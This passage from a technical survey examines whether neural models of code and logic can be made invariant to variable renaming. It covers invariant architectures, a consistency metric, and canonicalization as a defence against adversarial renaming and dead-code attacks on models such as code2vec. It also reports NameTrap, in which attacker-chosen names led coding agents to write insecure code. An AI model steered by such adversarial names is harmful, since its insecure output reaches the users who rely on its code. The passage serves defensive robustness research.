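The tree with every variable called VAR is invariant to renaming, but, like a shared token, it cannot distinguish Q(x, y) from Q(y, x) or Q(x, x) without the graph's extra edges. Keeping the names added five percentage points with the tree but nothing with the graph. The names therefore helped in the tree mainly by showing which leaves were the same variable, which the graph's edges already show.

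The networks that kept names had learned to rely on particular names. Shuffling the names preserves which leaves share a name, but it lowered the accuracy of the tree network with names to 82.3%, below that of the tree network without names.

Using a graph doesn't by itself make a model invariant to names, as the third row shows, and the same is true for code. *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (2020) reports how often models changed their predictions when some of the variables in Java methods were renamed. On the smallest of three datasets, GGNN, one of the graph networks that Yefet and colleagues attacked, changed about 30% of its predictions whether a quarter, half or three quarters of the variables were renamed. code2vec depended more on names, changing 63%, 72% and 75% of its predictions at those shares.

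### Renamer

A transformer normally has a separate learned vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. The names `total` and `count` therefore enter the network as different vectors, and the network has to learn from examples that swapping them throughout a program doesn't change what the program does.

An ordinary transformer may never fully learn to ignore the names of identifiers. Ankner, Renda and Carbin, in *Renamer* (2023), found that ordinary transformers did not become invariant to renaming even when they trained on tasks in which renaming never matters. Their own architecture, Renamer, is invariant whatever its weights and does not use random vectors.

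Renamer, a network that cannot tell names apart, was tested on a CPU simulation task. *Programming with Neural Surrogates of Programs* (Renda, 2024) describes a surrogate as a network that learns from a program's inputs and outputs to imitate the program and can then replace it. If renaming variables in the input doesn't change what the original program computes, it shouldn't change what the surrogate computes either. Renamer reduced the error by between 24.79% and 52.8% compared with an ordinary transformer. It was more accurate even though nobody was attacking it, presumably because the names carried no useful information for the task.

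### Random vectors in place of learned ones

*Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* (Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol, 2025) keeps the ordinary transformer and changes only its embeddings. Each variable has a vector with two parts. The first part is learned, is shared by all variables, and marks a token as a variable. The second part is random and different for each variable, so the model can tell which occurrences belong together. The random parts change at every training step, which prevents the model from learning anything about a particular one.

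The random part needs only a few numbers. Five numbers, each 1 or −1, give 2⁵ = 32 possible vectors, enough for 32 variables. But the two parts must have equal weight. When Işık and colleagues stopped scaling them to the same length, accuracy on one task fell from 90.76% to 29.53%.

That task used linear temporal logic, which describes how truth values change over time. For example, a ∧ Xb means that a is true now and b is true at the next step. The model had to write a sequence of steps that satisfies the formula, such as "a; b; then anything". A second task used propositional logic, where the model had to find truth values that make a formula true. For a ∨ b ("a or b"), setting a to true is enough.

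The main advantage of random vectors is that the model can handle more variables than appeared in training. A learned embedding for a sixth variable would be useless if no training formula had more than five, but a new random vector is as good as any other. Işık and colleagues trained on formulas with up to five variables and tested on formulas with up to ten. Their model solved 90.76% of the temporal formulas and 77.70% of the propositional ones. Training took 13% longer than with ordinary embeddings, and running the trained model required negligible extra computation.

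Like random placeholders, random vectors make a model invariant only on average.

### Computing alpha-covariance

Işık and colleagues introduced alpha-covariance, the consistency score described earlier. It equals 1 − (u − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the number of renamed versions of a problem and u is the number of different answers after undoing the renaming.

Suppose the problem is a ∨ b and the available names are a, b and c. There are six ways to name the two variables. Consider a model that always sets the alphabetically first variable to true:

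| Renamed formula | Model's answer | Answer after undoing the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| a ∨ b | a is true | a is true |
| b ∨ a | a is true | b is true |
| a ∨ c | a is true | a is true |
| c ∨ a | a is true | b is true |
| b ∨ c | b is true | a is true |
| c ∨ b | b is true | b is true |

Two different answers remain, so the score is 1 − (2 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.8. A model that always sets the first variable in the formula to true would score 1.

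All six answers in the table are correct, but the model scores 0.8 because alpha-covariance measures consistency, not accuracy. The score also depends on how many renamings the test includes. If a and b were the only names, there would be two renamings and two different answers, and the same model would score 0. The split between the two kinds of answer does not affect the score, so five of one kind and one of the other would also score 0.8.

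On temporal formulas with ten variables, the model with random vectors averaged 28.34%, which corresponds to about 86 different answers across the 120 renamings of each formula. An ordinary transformer trained on ten-variable formulas scored about the same, at 28.42%.

### One stream for each variable

*Names Don't Matter*, by Işık and Wenchao Li, replaces the random vectors with an architecture that is exactly consistent. Their Symbol-Invariant Transformer makes one copy of the input, called a stream, for each variable. In each stream, one variable gets a vector meaning "this one" and all the others get a vector meaning "another one". For the formula a ∧ (b ∨ ¬c), where ¬ means "not", the streams are:

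| Stream | Input |
|---|---|
| a | THIS ∧ (OTHER ∨ ¬OTHER) |
| b | OTHER ∧ (THIS ∨ ¬OTHER) |
| c | OTHER ∧ (OTHER ∨ ¬THIS) |

The same weights process every stream. The network has only two embeddings for variables, THIS and OTHER, however many variables the formula contains.

A single stream is missing information. In stream a, the formula could just as well be a ∧ (b ∨ ¬b), in which the part in brackets is always true. The network therefore combines the streams after each has processed its own copy. Let H(i, j) be the vector at position j in stream i, and let k be the number of streams. The combined vector G(j) is

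- H(i, j), if position j holds variable i
- the average of H(1, j), …, H(k, j), if position j holds anything else, such as ∧

Each stream then receives information from this combined view through attention, the operation a transformer uses to gather information from other positions. The vector at b's position comes from stream b and the vector at c's position comes from stream c, so the network can now distinguish the two variables.

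At the end, the network scores every possible output token. For tokens with a fixed meaning, such as 0 and 1, it averages the scores from all the streams. For a variable, it uses the score that the variable's own stream gives to THIS. If the highest score overall is the one stream b gives to THIS, the network outputs b.

Işık and Li removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered. In the full model, each output stream reads the matching input stream. When every output stream read the combined view of the input instead, accuracy on propositional formulas dropped from 95.05% to 28.51%, because the output streams had no information about which variable each one represented. Removing the combined view everywhere lowered accuracy to 72.35%.

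### Why renaming cannot change the answer

The proof follows the data through the network. Let g be a renaming that permutes the variables, for example a to b, b to c and c to a.

1. Renaming the input by g only reorders the streams. The stream that used to belong to a now belongs to b, but its content is the same, because its text contains only THIS and OTHER.
2. Every operation within a stream uses the same weights in all of them. If P is such an operation and π reorders the streams, then P(πH) = πP(H).
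3. Combining the streams gives the same result in any order. An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Wherever a variable stands, the network takes the vector from that variable's stream, which has moved along with the name.
4. The scores of the fixed tokens are averages too, so they stay the same. The score that a used to get now goes to b. If the network would have written a, it now writes b.

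The network generates its output one token at a time, taking each token as input before generating the next. Every token so far is the renamed version of the original token, so the same argument applies at the next step.

Işık and Li call this invariance, but their result is f(gx) = g f(x), which is equivariance in the terms used here. This equality holds for any weights, except for rounding errors. Adding numbers in a different order may give slightly different sums, which could matter if two tokens had almost exactly the same score. Alpha-covariance was 100.0% in all the tests with three to five variables.

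### Results in logic

The table compares four models on formulas with up to five variables. The "shuffled names" model is an ordinary transformer trained throughout on randomly renamed formulas. In the "full data" columns, the ordinary transformer was trained on unmodified examples. The other three models were trained on the harder kind of dataset described earlier, in which the variables always first appeared in the same order in the solutions.

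| Model | Propositional, full data | Propositional, a tenth of the data | Temporal, full data | Temporal, a tenth of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 95.62% | 63.26% | 98.23% | 87.47% |
| Shuffled names | 93.85% | 57.48% | 97.96% | 89.50% |
| Random vectors | 93.25% | 55.23% | 95.94% | 87.32% |
| Symbol-Invariant Transformer | 98.03% | 70.43% | 98.24% | 93.46% |

The Symbol-Invariant Transformer had the highest accuracy in every column, and its lead over the ordinary transformer was larger when data was scarce, which makes sense because it doesn't have to relearn the same pattern for each combination of names. Shuffling names in training also made the models more consistent, though not fully consistent. On propositional formulas with five variables, their alpha-covariance was 93.23%, compared with 76.02% for the ordinary transformer.

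On the harder test with up to ten variables and longer formulas, the Symbol-Invariant Transformer solved 95.05% of the propositional formulas, compared with the 77.70% that Işık and colleagues had reported for random vectors. On temporal formulas it did no better than random vectors, solving 90.47% against 90.76%. Işık and Li's explanation is that the propositional formulas include operators such as "exclusive or", which require a model to relate variables to one another, whereas the main difficulty in the temporal formulas is keeping track of time.

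They also ran GPT-5.2, then a leading general-purpose language model, on a smaller sample of the same test, with four worked examples in the prompt. It solved 99.49% of the propositional formulas, more than the specialised model, but only 81.45% of the temporal ones. It averaged 37 seconds per temporal formula, while the Symbol-Invariant Transformer took about 5 milliseconds for a propositional formula with ten variables.

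GPT-5.2's alpha-covariance on propositional formulas with five variables was 1.03%, meaning that almost every renaming led to a different answer. Işık and Li switched off the model's reasoning for this measurement to save money, so the figure doesn't apply to the setup that solved 99.49%. Many formulas also have several solutions, so a model can change its answer after a renaming and still be correct.

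These results don't show how invariant networks would perform on ordinary code. The variables in the logic tasks have meaningless single-letter names, so an invariant network loses no information by ignoring them. Işık and colleagues point out that variables called electricity bill and water bill may be interchangeable to a computer, but a reader can tell from their names what the code is about. On tasks that depend on such clues, an invariant network could do worse than an ordinary one.

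### Architecture or preprocessing

Canonical text loses only the names, so the advantage an architecture might offer over it is easier learning. The results with a tenth of the data suggest that the architecture does make learning easier. But Işık and Li did not test an ordinary transformer that reads canonical text in both training and use, so their experiments don't show whether the architecture learns better than an ordinary transformer with that preprocessing.

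The theorem also covers fewer renamings than a good canonicalizer does, because it applies only when each name changes in the same way throughout the text. The two Python functions in the previous section don't meet this condition, because the second uses x for two different variables. The Symbol-Invariant Transformer would create five streams for the first function and four for the second, and could give different answers. To prevent this, a tool would first have to work out the scopes and give each declaration its own name. Canonicalization takes very little more work than that, since the only remaining step is to number the declarations. FormulaNet avoids this problem because it resolves the scopes when it builds the graph.

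Preprocessing needs an order in which to number the variables, and some kinds of data don't provide one. Phua and Inoue (2024), in *Variable Assignment Invariant Neural Networks for Learning Logic Programs*, trained a network to find the rules of a system whose variables switch on and off. In one system, p switches on if q was on. A second system is identical except that p and q have swapped names. Phua and Inoue relabel the variables before passing them to the network and restore the names afterwards. The variable whose rule the network has to find always becomes v0. If the other variable in the rule becomes v1, both systems have the rule "v0 switches on if v1 was on", and the network has to learn it only once.

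This works only if the remaining variables also get matching labels. Phua and Inoue's implementation rotates the list of variables until the right one comes first. Rotating p, q, r to start with q gives q, r, p, so p becomes v2 and the second system gets a different rule from the first. This difficulty does not arise for programs, because renaming cannot change the order of declarations in the text.

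Preprocessing takes much less computation for programs with many variables. A canonicalizer processes the text once, and the network then runs as usual. For a text of L tokens, the computation for attention in an ordinary transformer grows with L². With S streams it grows with S × L², so a function with 20 names needs about 20 times as much computation for attention. Memory use also grows with the number of streams. In the temporal logic experiments, it rose from 1.9 to 3.9 GB when the number of variables increased from five to ten. Işık and Li consider the resource requirements prohibitive for programs with hundreds of local variables.

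Both approaches have trouble with certain kinds of new names. If no program in the training data has more than 20 variables, a model with a separate embedding for each placeholder has never learned what to do with var21. The Symbol-Invariant Transformer can add another stream, but it cannot introduce a variable that is missing from its input, because that variable would have no stream. A model that writes canonical text can introduce one by producing the next unused placeholder. Işık and Li suggest keeping spare streams for new variables.

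Preprocessing works with any existing model, including one whose weights only its developer can change, though a model that has never seen placeholders may handle them less well. Changing the architecture normally requires new training. Işık and Li instead converted a trained transformer by using its embedding of one variable as THIS and that of another as OTHER, then training it a little further. This worked only for the version without the combined view. After five more passes through the training data, accuracy was 90.55% on propositional formulas with up to five variables, down from 95.57% before the conversion, and 95.12% on temporal formulas, down from 97.96%.

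## Robustness gained and accuracy lost when names are removed as a defence

Removing names stops renaming attacks, but it also removes clues that help the model with ordinary code. Yefet and colleagues measured both effects on code2vec, a function-naming model that was only 6% robust to DAMP, their gradient-based attack.

### Eight defences for code2vec

Some defences change only the input to an already trained model. The simplest replaces every variable name with UNK. Outlier detection replaces at most one name per method. It measures the distance between each variable name's vector and the average vector of the other identifiers and literals in the method. If the largest distance exceeds a threshold, it replaces the name farthest from its average with UNK.

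Other defences require new training. One is to replace the names with UNK in the training data as well. Adversarial training keeps the names but pairs every training example x with a renamed version x′, produced by one step of the attack. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, J(θ, x, y) + J(θ, x′, y), where y is the correct label. This made training about three times slower. Adversarial fine-tuning follows ordinary training with one more pass through the data, using only renamed examples. Yefet and colleagues also trained three models with small vocabularies, so that rarer names become UNK.

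| Defence | New training? | F1, no attack | Robustness to renaming, any wrong answer | Robustness to renaming, "run" as the chosen wrong answer | Robustness to an added variable, any wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 100 | 6.0% | 51.52% | 22.83% |
| Names hidden at test time only | no | 79.98 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Outlier detection | no | 97.92 | 74.35% | 96.49% | 96.73% |
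| Names hidden in training and testing | yes | 90.40 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | yes | 94.98 | 68.80% | 94.48% | 99.33% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | yes | 85.12 | 13.59% | 68.94% | 31.07% |
| Vocabulary of 10,000 | yes | 92.66 | 6.56% | 45.78% | 31.13% |
| Vocabulary of 50,000 | yes | 98.00 | 3.18% | 40.48% | 20.01% |
| Vocabulary of 100,000 | yes | 98.99 | 2.61% | 32.48% | 19.64% |

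Hiding all the names was the only defence that gave full robustness to renaming. Outlier detection and adversarial training reduced accuracy less and still stopped most attacks, but their robustness depends on what the attacker knows. Yefet and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the model but not any defence placed in front of it. An attacker who knew about outlier detection could search only for names with vectors close to the others in the method. They didn't test such an attacker, so the 74.35% figure probably overstates outlier detection's robustness in that case.

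The protection also varied with the wrong answer the attacker wanted. Outlier detection raised robustness from 10.39% to 99.98% when the target was "mergeFrom", but only from 55.65% to 60.27% when it was "load". Adversarial training raised robustness for "load" to 88.29%.

Small vocabularies hardly helped, because an attacker can still choose among the remaining names. Adversarial fine-tuning did worse than adversarial training on every measure, which surprised Yefet and colleagues.

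In the last column, the attacker adds an unused variable and searches for a harmful name for it. Hiding names makes that search pointless, but the added declaration still changes the syntax tree. The 100% in this column is therefore an experimental result and does not have the guarantee that covers renaming.

*Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025) extends the idea behind outlier detection by using a language model to judge whether the names in a program look natural. It reports that this method can detect more than 80% of the examples produced by leading renaming attacks. Its defence, EP-Shield, repairs the suspicious names and outperformed adversarial fine-tuning by up to 83.36%. It can still miss attacks that use natural-looking names.

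### Why the undefended model scores 100

The original code2vec model has an F1 score of 100 because Yefet and colleagues tested the defences only on methods that it had named correctly. Any other model could only match that score or do worse.

Suppose the original model is right on 400 of 1,000 methods, and a model without names is right on 360 of those 400 and on 30 of the other 600. Accuracy falls from 100% to 90% on the 400 methods, but only from 40% to 39% on all 1,000. Evaluating only on methods the original model got right can therefore exaggerate how much accuracy a defence loses, and it would hide any overall improvement.

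Compton and colleagues trained code2vec on the same collection of Java projects and scored it on a complete test set. Their model with ordinary names had an F1 score of 0.431, and their model trained and tested with random strings as names scored 0.386. This relative loss of 10.4% is close to the 9.6% that Yefet and colleagues found, so selecting test examples seems to have had little effect on the relative loss, though the two teams trained their models separately. The absolute loss on the complete test set was 4.5 points, less than half of the 9.6 points in the table.

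### Hiding names before or after training

Hiding the names only at test time gave an F1 score of 79.98, while hiding them in training too gave 90.40. Both models received the same text at test time, so the gap comes from the difference in training.

A model trained on ordinary code learns to rely on informative names. If those names are all later replaced with UNK, the inputs no longer resemble its training data, and the model still relies on the missing names. A model trained without names learns to use the remaining information, such as library calls, literals and the shape of the syntax tree.

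Compton and colleagues found the same pattern:

| Test code | Trained on ordinary names | Trained on random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 0.431 | 0.384 |
| Random strings | 0.343 | 0.386 |

Hiding names at test time lowered the ordinary model's score by 0.088, and retraining recovered 0.043 of that. In the experiment by Yefet and colleagues, retraining recovered 10.42 of the 20.02 points lost. In both cases, about half of the loss came from the mismatch between training and test inputs, which retraining could avoid.

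The retrained model did almost equally well on ordinary names, but the guarantee holds only if the code is also anonymized at test time. The model's vocabulary still contains words from method names and literals, which an attacker could otherwise use as variable names.

Gonçalves (2025), in *Robustness of AI Models in Software Vulnerability Detection*, tested LLaMA 3.2, a language model with 1.23 billion parameters, with a layer that replaces names with placeholders. He started from a version already trained to find vulnerabilities in code with placeholders, so that the layer's output would match the training data. The model's F1 score was 66% on such code and 59% after a mixture of changes that included renaming, adding unused code and rewriting loops. Further training on changed programs raised the score to 65%. Adding the placeholder layer in front of this model gave 63%.

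The guarantee may have caused the last two points of accuracy loss, but the test set contained only about 1,000 functions, so that difference could also be chance. Some mismatch may also have returned, because the final stage of training used code in which many variables kept their original names.

### Better vectors from code without names

For other tasks, a second, simpler model can classify code using the vectors that code2vec produces for each method. Compton and colleagues tested whether these vectors improve when code2vec trains without variable names. They combined the vectors of all the methods in a Java class, for example by averaging them, and trained a linear classifier on the result. To detect duplicates, they gave the classifier the difference between the vectors of the two pieces of code.

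They compared ordinary names with two replacements: placeholders that show type and scope, and random strings, which code2vec reads as UNK. The scores are Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier:

κ = (accuracy − accuracy of guessing) / (1 − accuracy of guessing)

| Task | Ordinary names | Type and scope | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two libraries a file uses | 0.952 | 0.959 | 0.991 |
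| Kind of algorithm, seven categories | 0.699 | 0.751 | 0.758 |
| Duplicate files | 0.938 | 0.936 | 0.926 |
| Duplicate functions | 0.645 | 0.634 | 0.657 |
| Files with bugs | 0.265 | 0.272 | 0.285 |
| Kind of malware, three categories | 0.448 | 0.424 | 0.449 |
| Author, 13 programmers | 0.261 | 0.223 | 0.200 |

Random strings gave statistically significant improvements in recognising libraries, algorithms, duplicate functions and bugs, but some of these gains are small. The algorithm dataset has only 182 files, so a difference of 0.059 is eight or nine files. The significance tests also compared repeated splits of the same files. These splits are not independent, which can make a difference look more certain than it is.

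The ordinary model's sensitivity to names helps explain the gains. When Compton and colleagues misspelled the variable `done` as `don` in one method, the model's top prediction became "createMessage", with 75.07% probability. With the correct spelling, "isDone" had been its second choice, at 29.79%. In a factorial function, renaming `n` to `total` changed the prediction from "factorial" to "getTotal", at 84.21%. Nobody had searched for harmful names in either case. Two implementations of the same algorithm can therefore get very different vectors just because their programmers chose different names.

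Names helped identify authors, since programmers have their own naming habits. For malware, hiding names made almost no difference. Malware writers often scramble names themselves, and the tool that reconstructed the Java code had failed to recover some of the remaining names.

Placeholders that include type and scope preserve more information than UNK, but they never performed significantly better than random strings and performed significantly worse on three tasks. Compton and colleagues therefore recommend hiding names completely unless the task depends on them. This advice may not apply to other models, because code2vec breaks a method into separate paths, whereas the variable-misuse models described earlier depended heavily on knowing which uses belong to the same variable.

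### The price in terms of information

Information theory quantifies what an ideal model loses when names are removed. Let Y be the correct answer, S the canonical text of a program and N its original names. Together, S and N contain everything in the original program except comments and layout.

Log loss measures how much probability a model gave to the correct answer. If that probability was q, the loss is −log₂ q. It is 0 for a model that was certain and right, and 1 bit for a model that gave the answer a probability of one half. The best possible model predicts the true probabilities, and its average loss is the entropy H, the uncertainty that remains about the answer. This is H(Y | S, N) with names and H(Y | S) without them. Removing the names therefore raises the lowest achievable loss by

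H(Y | S) − H(Y | S, N) = I(Y; N | S)

which is the conditional mutual information: what the names reveal about the answer to someone who already knows the structure.

For example, suppose one Java method contains only `return this.name;` and is called `getName`, and another contains only `return this.title;` and is called `getTitle`. If the tool also replaces field names, both bodies become `return this.var1;`. An ideal model could predict each method's name with certainty from the original body. After the replacement, if the two methods are equally common, it can only give each name a probability of one half, so 1 bit of information about the method's name is lost.

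If the answer depends only on what the program does, such as whether a self-contained function can divide by zero, removing names loses no information about the answer. Renaming doesn't change behaviour, so S already determines Y and both entropies are zero. Real datasets don't fit this case exactly, because a function cut out of its project lacks context that its names may hint at, and some labels are wrong.

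Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, give a reason to use conditional mutual information to measure how much worse a model does without names. They consider how much extra information, such as names, can reduce a model's loss, and require that this benefit not grow when the answers are simplified without losing anything relevant to the extra information. If there are at least three possible answers, conditional mutual information is the only measure that meets this requirement, up to a constant factor. With two answers, such as "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable", other measures meet it too.

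### What invariance costs in accuracy

Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, work out the price in terms of accuracy. An invariant model must give the same answer to every program in a set C of alpha-equivalent programs, so it does best by choosing the most common correct answer in that set. Its highest possible accuracy is

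Σ_C max_y Σ_{x in C} P(x, y)

where P(x, y) is the probability of meeting program x with correct answer y. For the two methods above, this is 50%. If the same answer is the most likely one for every program in a set, invariance costs nothing there.

They also prove that ideal adversarial training can do no better under attack than ideal normalization if every change the attacker makes is reversible, as renaming is. An attacker who may choose any names can turn a program into any version that differs only in its names. If the model gives different answers for two of these versions, at least one answer is wrong, and the attacker can pick a version that gets a wrong answer. The model is therefore safe only if it gives the same answer for every version, as a model given canonical text does.

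Adversarial training cannot keep the full benefit of names and also make a model completely robust. In the experiment by Yefet and colleagues, the adversarially trained model scored 4.58 F1 points higher than the model retrained without names, but renaming could still overturn 31.2% of its correct answers.

The effectiveness of adversarial training also depends on the attack used in training. Wang and colleagues trained a model to identify who wrote C++ programs and defended it against changes such as rewritten loops and different input and output commands. To finish adversarial training within a month, they had to use a weakened attack. The model reached about 60% accuracy against that attack, but only 25.1% against the full version. A model that read normalized code reached 71.5%. Normalizing the dataset took less than 12 hours, whereas adversarial training took more than 20 days.

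Their normalizer does not change variable and function names, because doing so could hide evidence of who wrote the code. In the notation above, I(Y; N | S) is large for this task.

### Why a real model can gain from losing names

I(Y; N | S) is never negative, so an ideal model cannot gain from losing names. Yet Compton and colleagues found gains. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a way to explain them. They measure how much a restricted family of models V can learn from an input X. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average log loss that any model in V can achieve with the input, and H_V(Y) the lowest it can achieve without it. The usable information is

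I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible model, V-usable information equals ordinary mutual information, which no preprocessing can increase. If V is a restricted family of models, preprocessing can increase it. For example, decrypting a message adds no information for someone with unlimited computing power, but it lets a normal language model use the information already there. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) uses the same idea to measure how difficult a dataset is for a particular kind of model.

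Canonicalization can help in a similar way. Without it, a model has to learn that thousands of programs that differ only in their identifier names are equivalent. A sufficiently flexible model could learn to ignore the names, but may not with limited training data. It may also learn naming habits that don't hold elsewhere. Compton and colleagues trained on popular GitHub projects, where names tend to follow good practice, and tested the resulting code vectors on code from other sources.

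A limited model can also lose more than I(Y; N | S). Even if a function's structure shows that it sorts a list, the model may be unable to work this out without a name such as `sorted_items`. Removing the name would then reduce the model's accuracy even though I(Y; N | S) is zero. Whether a particular model gains or loses therefore has to be measured for each task.

### When the defence pays

Suppose that attackers have renamed a share p of the inputs. Let "clean" be the accuracy of the ordinary model on unattacked code, "attacked" its accuracy on attacked code, and "canonical" the accuracy of a model trained and tested on canonical text. Renaming cannot affect the canonical model, so its accuracy is the same on both kinds of input, assuming that the attacked programs are otherwise no harder. The ordinary model's overall accuracy is

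(1 − p) × clean + p × attacked

Setting this equal to "canonical" and solving for p gives the break-even share:

p* = (clean − canonical) / (clean − attacked)

The defence improves overall accuracy if attackers have renamed more than this share of the inputs. All three numbers must use the same metric and test programs. The defence table above can't be used for this calculation because F1 counts individual words in a name, while robustness counts whole predictions.

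The scores from Compton and colleagues do meet this condition, if random strings in place of all the names count as the attack. The ordinary model scored 0.431 on clean code and 0.343 on attacked code, and the retrained model scored 0.386:

p* = (0.431 − 0.386) / (0.431 − 0.343) = 0.045 / 0.088 ≈ 51%

The formula is exact for accuracy and approximate for F1. Against this crude attack, removing names improves the overall score only if more than half of the inputs have scrambled names. An attack that searched for harmful names would lower the score further, which would reduce this break-even share, p*. But because no score can fall below zero, p* cannot be less than the relative loss on clean code, which here is 0.045 / 0.431, or about 10%. If the model does better without names, as it did at recognising algorithms, removing them helps even when nobody attacks.

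Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, found that renaming did much less damage to code2seq, a successor to code2vec that writes a function's name word by word. A gradient-based attack that renamed parameters lowered its F1 score by 4.7 points, from 41.4. A model that already resists renaming has less to gain from the removal of names. The study did not include canonical text, but if canonical text lowered code2seq's score by a tenth, as it did code2vec's, the loss would be 4.1 points and the break-even share of attacked inputs would be about 88%.

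The formula treats all mistakes as equally serious, but missing a piece of malicious code may be much worse than misjudging a harmless program. If a mistake on an attacked input is k times as costly, the break-even share becomes

p* = L / (L + kG)

where L is the accuracy lost on clean code and G the accuracy gained on attacked code. In the example from Compton and colleagues, L is 0.045 and G is 0.043. With k = 10, the break-even share falls from 51% to about 9%.

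This version also works for defences that stop only some attacks. In the authorship experiment, normalization lowered one model's accuracy on clean code from 88.4% to 78.7% but raised its accuracy under the full attack from 0.9% to 71.5%. With k = 1, the break-even share is 9.7 / (9.7 + 70.6), or about 12%.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *NameTrap* that six current coding agents completed code insecurely in 1.3% to 13.1% of cases with neutral names and in 23.4% to 56.0% with names chosen by an attacker. The rate for the original files was 0% because the researchers had kept only files that produced no insecure code in ten attempts. Further attempts with the original names might therefore have produced some insecure code too. Using 0% as the clean rate would exaggerate how much neutral names increase insecure completions and make the break-even share too high.

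## Changes to a program that placeholder names do not neutralise

Placeholder names neutralise only renaming, which is one of many ways to rewrite a program without changing what it does. *CoDefense* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 attacks from 2020 to 2023 on models of code. Thirteen of them rename variables, but ten insert code that has no effect or restructure the program, usually in combination with renaming.

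### What stays readable

A tool has renamed the Python function below, along with its parameters and local variable. It is still obvious that the function checks a password.

```python
def func1(var1: Account, var2):
    # log the user in
    var3 = hashlib.sha256(var2).hexdigest()
    if var3 != var1.password_hash:
        raise ValueError("wrong password")
    return True
```

| What remains | Why it stays | What an attacker can still do |
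|---|---|---|
| Library calls, such as `hashlib.sha256` | The library defines the name | Add calls, or use a different call with the same effect |
| Attributes, such as `password_hash` | Code in other files may use them | Rename them throughout the project |
| Strings, such as `"wrong password"` | They are part of what the program outputs | Add strings that the program never uses |
| Type names, such as `Account` | Java needs them to compile; Python usually doesn't | Rename the class, or in Python write a different annotation |
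| Comments | They have no effect, so a tool can delete them | Write anything, if the tool keeps them |

Programmers can choose their own names for imported libraries, such as `h` in `import hashlib as h`. Barkhordar and Thapa's normalizer keeps imported names, which suited their experiment. If it were used as a defence, an attacker could use any word as the alias.

Normalized code can still reveal its source. Barkhordar and Thapa tested whether language models could recognise the source of model-written code or favoured their own. After normalization, ten of the twelve results fell to chance, and the other two followed a difference in length that the normalizer had not removed. But a simple classifier trained on sequences of two to five characters could still tell most of the normalized pairs apart.

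Code can still reveal who wrote it after heavy rewriting. In *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code* (2022), Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues tried to hide which of 30 programmers wrote a piece of code. Their strongest tool was Tigress, an obfuscator that makes programs hard to understand. A classifier trained on its output still named the right programmer up to 24% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing.

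### One new line can change many placeholders

Numbering by first appearance has a weakness of its own. This is the canonical form of the function that averages prices, from the earlier example:

```python
def func1(var1, var2):
    var3 = [var4.price * var2 for var4 in var1]
    return round(sum(var3) / len(var1), 2)
```

Suppose someone adds `debug = 0` at the start of the body and never uses the variable:

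```python
def func1(var1, var2):
    var3 = 0
    var4 = [var5.price * var2 for var5 in var1]
    return round(sum(var4) / len(var1), 2)
```

The new variable is numbered 3, so the list becomes 4 and the loop variable becomes 5. The edit added only one line but changed four of the ten original placeholders. If 20 variables first appeared below that line, every occurrence of all 20 would change.

The other numbering rules respond differently:

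| Rule | Effect of the new line on existing placeholders | How an attacker could cause more changes |
|---|---|---|
| Order of first appearance | Two variables get new numbers | Declare more unused variables near the top |
| Frequency | None, because `debug` occurs only once and gets the last number | Use the new variable many times in code that has no effect |
| Type and scope | None, because the function has no other local integers | Declare unused variables of other types |
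| Random draw | Any of them may change, as with every new draw | Submit the program again to get another draw |
| One shared token | None | There are no numbers to change |

The new numbers should do little harm to a model that has learned to treat placeholders as interchangeable. Drawing placeholders at random during training encourages this, because the same variable gets a different placeholder each time. The Symbol-Invariant Transformer has no numbers to shift, but an unused variable would add a stream and so affect its averages.

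Reordering statements causes a similar problem. A program that sets `width = 2`, then `height = 3`, and returns `width - height` ends with `return var1 - var2` after renaming. If the programmer sets `height` first, the last line becomes `return var2 - var1`, even though nobody edited it.

A tool could put independent statements in a fixed order before numbering the variables. It can identify them by building a dependence graph, which records where each statement gets its data and which conditions control whether it runs. Wang, Su and Ma (2008), in *Program normalization for removing code variations*, transformed such graphs so that equivalent code written in different ways received the same graph. Sağlam, Brödel and colleagues, in *Detecting Automatic Software Plagiarism via Token Sequence Normalization*, use dependence graphs to detect copied programs disguised with inserted statements.

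The rule for ordering the statements can't use the original names, because an attacker chooses those. It can't use the placeholder numbers either, because they depend on the order. In the example, the tool could sort by the assigned values, 2 and 3, but if both were 2, it would have to compare how the program uses the two variables later.

### Why 100% robustness to dead code is a narrow result

Dead code has no effect on a program's result. In the comparison of defences above, code2vec without variable names was 100% robust to an attack that inserts dead code. Yefet and colleagues describe this defence as 100% robust "by construction", but when the attacker inserts dead code, the construction guarantees robustness only to the choice of name.

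Without the defence, adding the unused variable `int upperhexdigits;` to the sorting method changed code2vec's prediction from "sort" to "escape", with a probability of 100%. Adding `int introsorter = 0;` to a method that finds an element's position changed the prediction from "indexOf" to "sort", again with a probability of 100%. Random names overturned about 45% of the model's correct predictions, while the names found by DAMP overturned more than three quarters.

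With names hidden, every version of the inserted line becomes `int UNK;`, so the test covers a single fixed addition. An attacker could instead add several variables, change their types or give them initial values. Because code2vec also reads literals, the line `String s = "upperhexdigits";` could bring the misleading word back into the model's input. Yefet and colleagues didn't try such additions. They also didn't test swapping statements or operators, because gradients can't guide a search over those changes.

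Deleting unused variables before the code reaches the model would stop this attack. A compiler can easily find a variable that no later line reads. But an attacker can put the extra code behind a condition that is never true, such as `if (n % 2 == 2)`. A tool may recognise that condition, but as Yefet and colleagues point out, no algorithm can find all unreachable code.

### Why no normal form covers all behaviour

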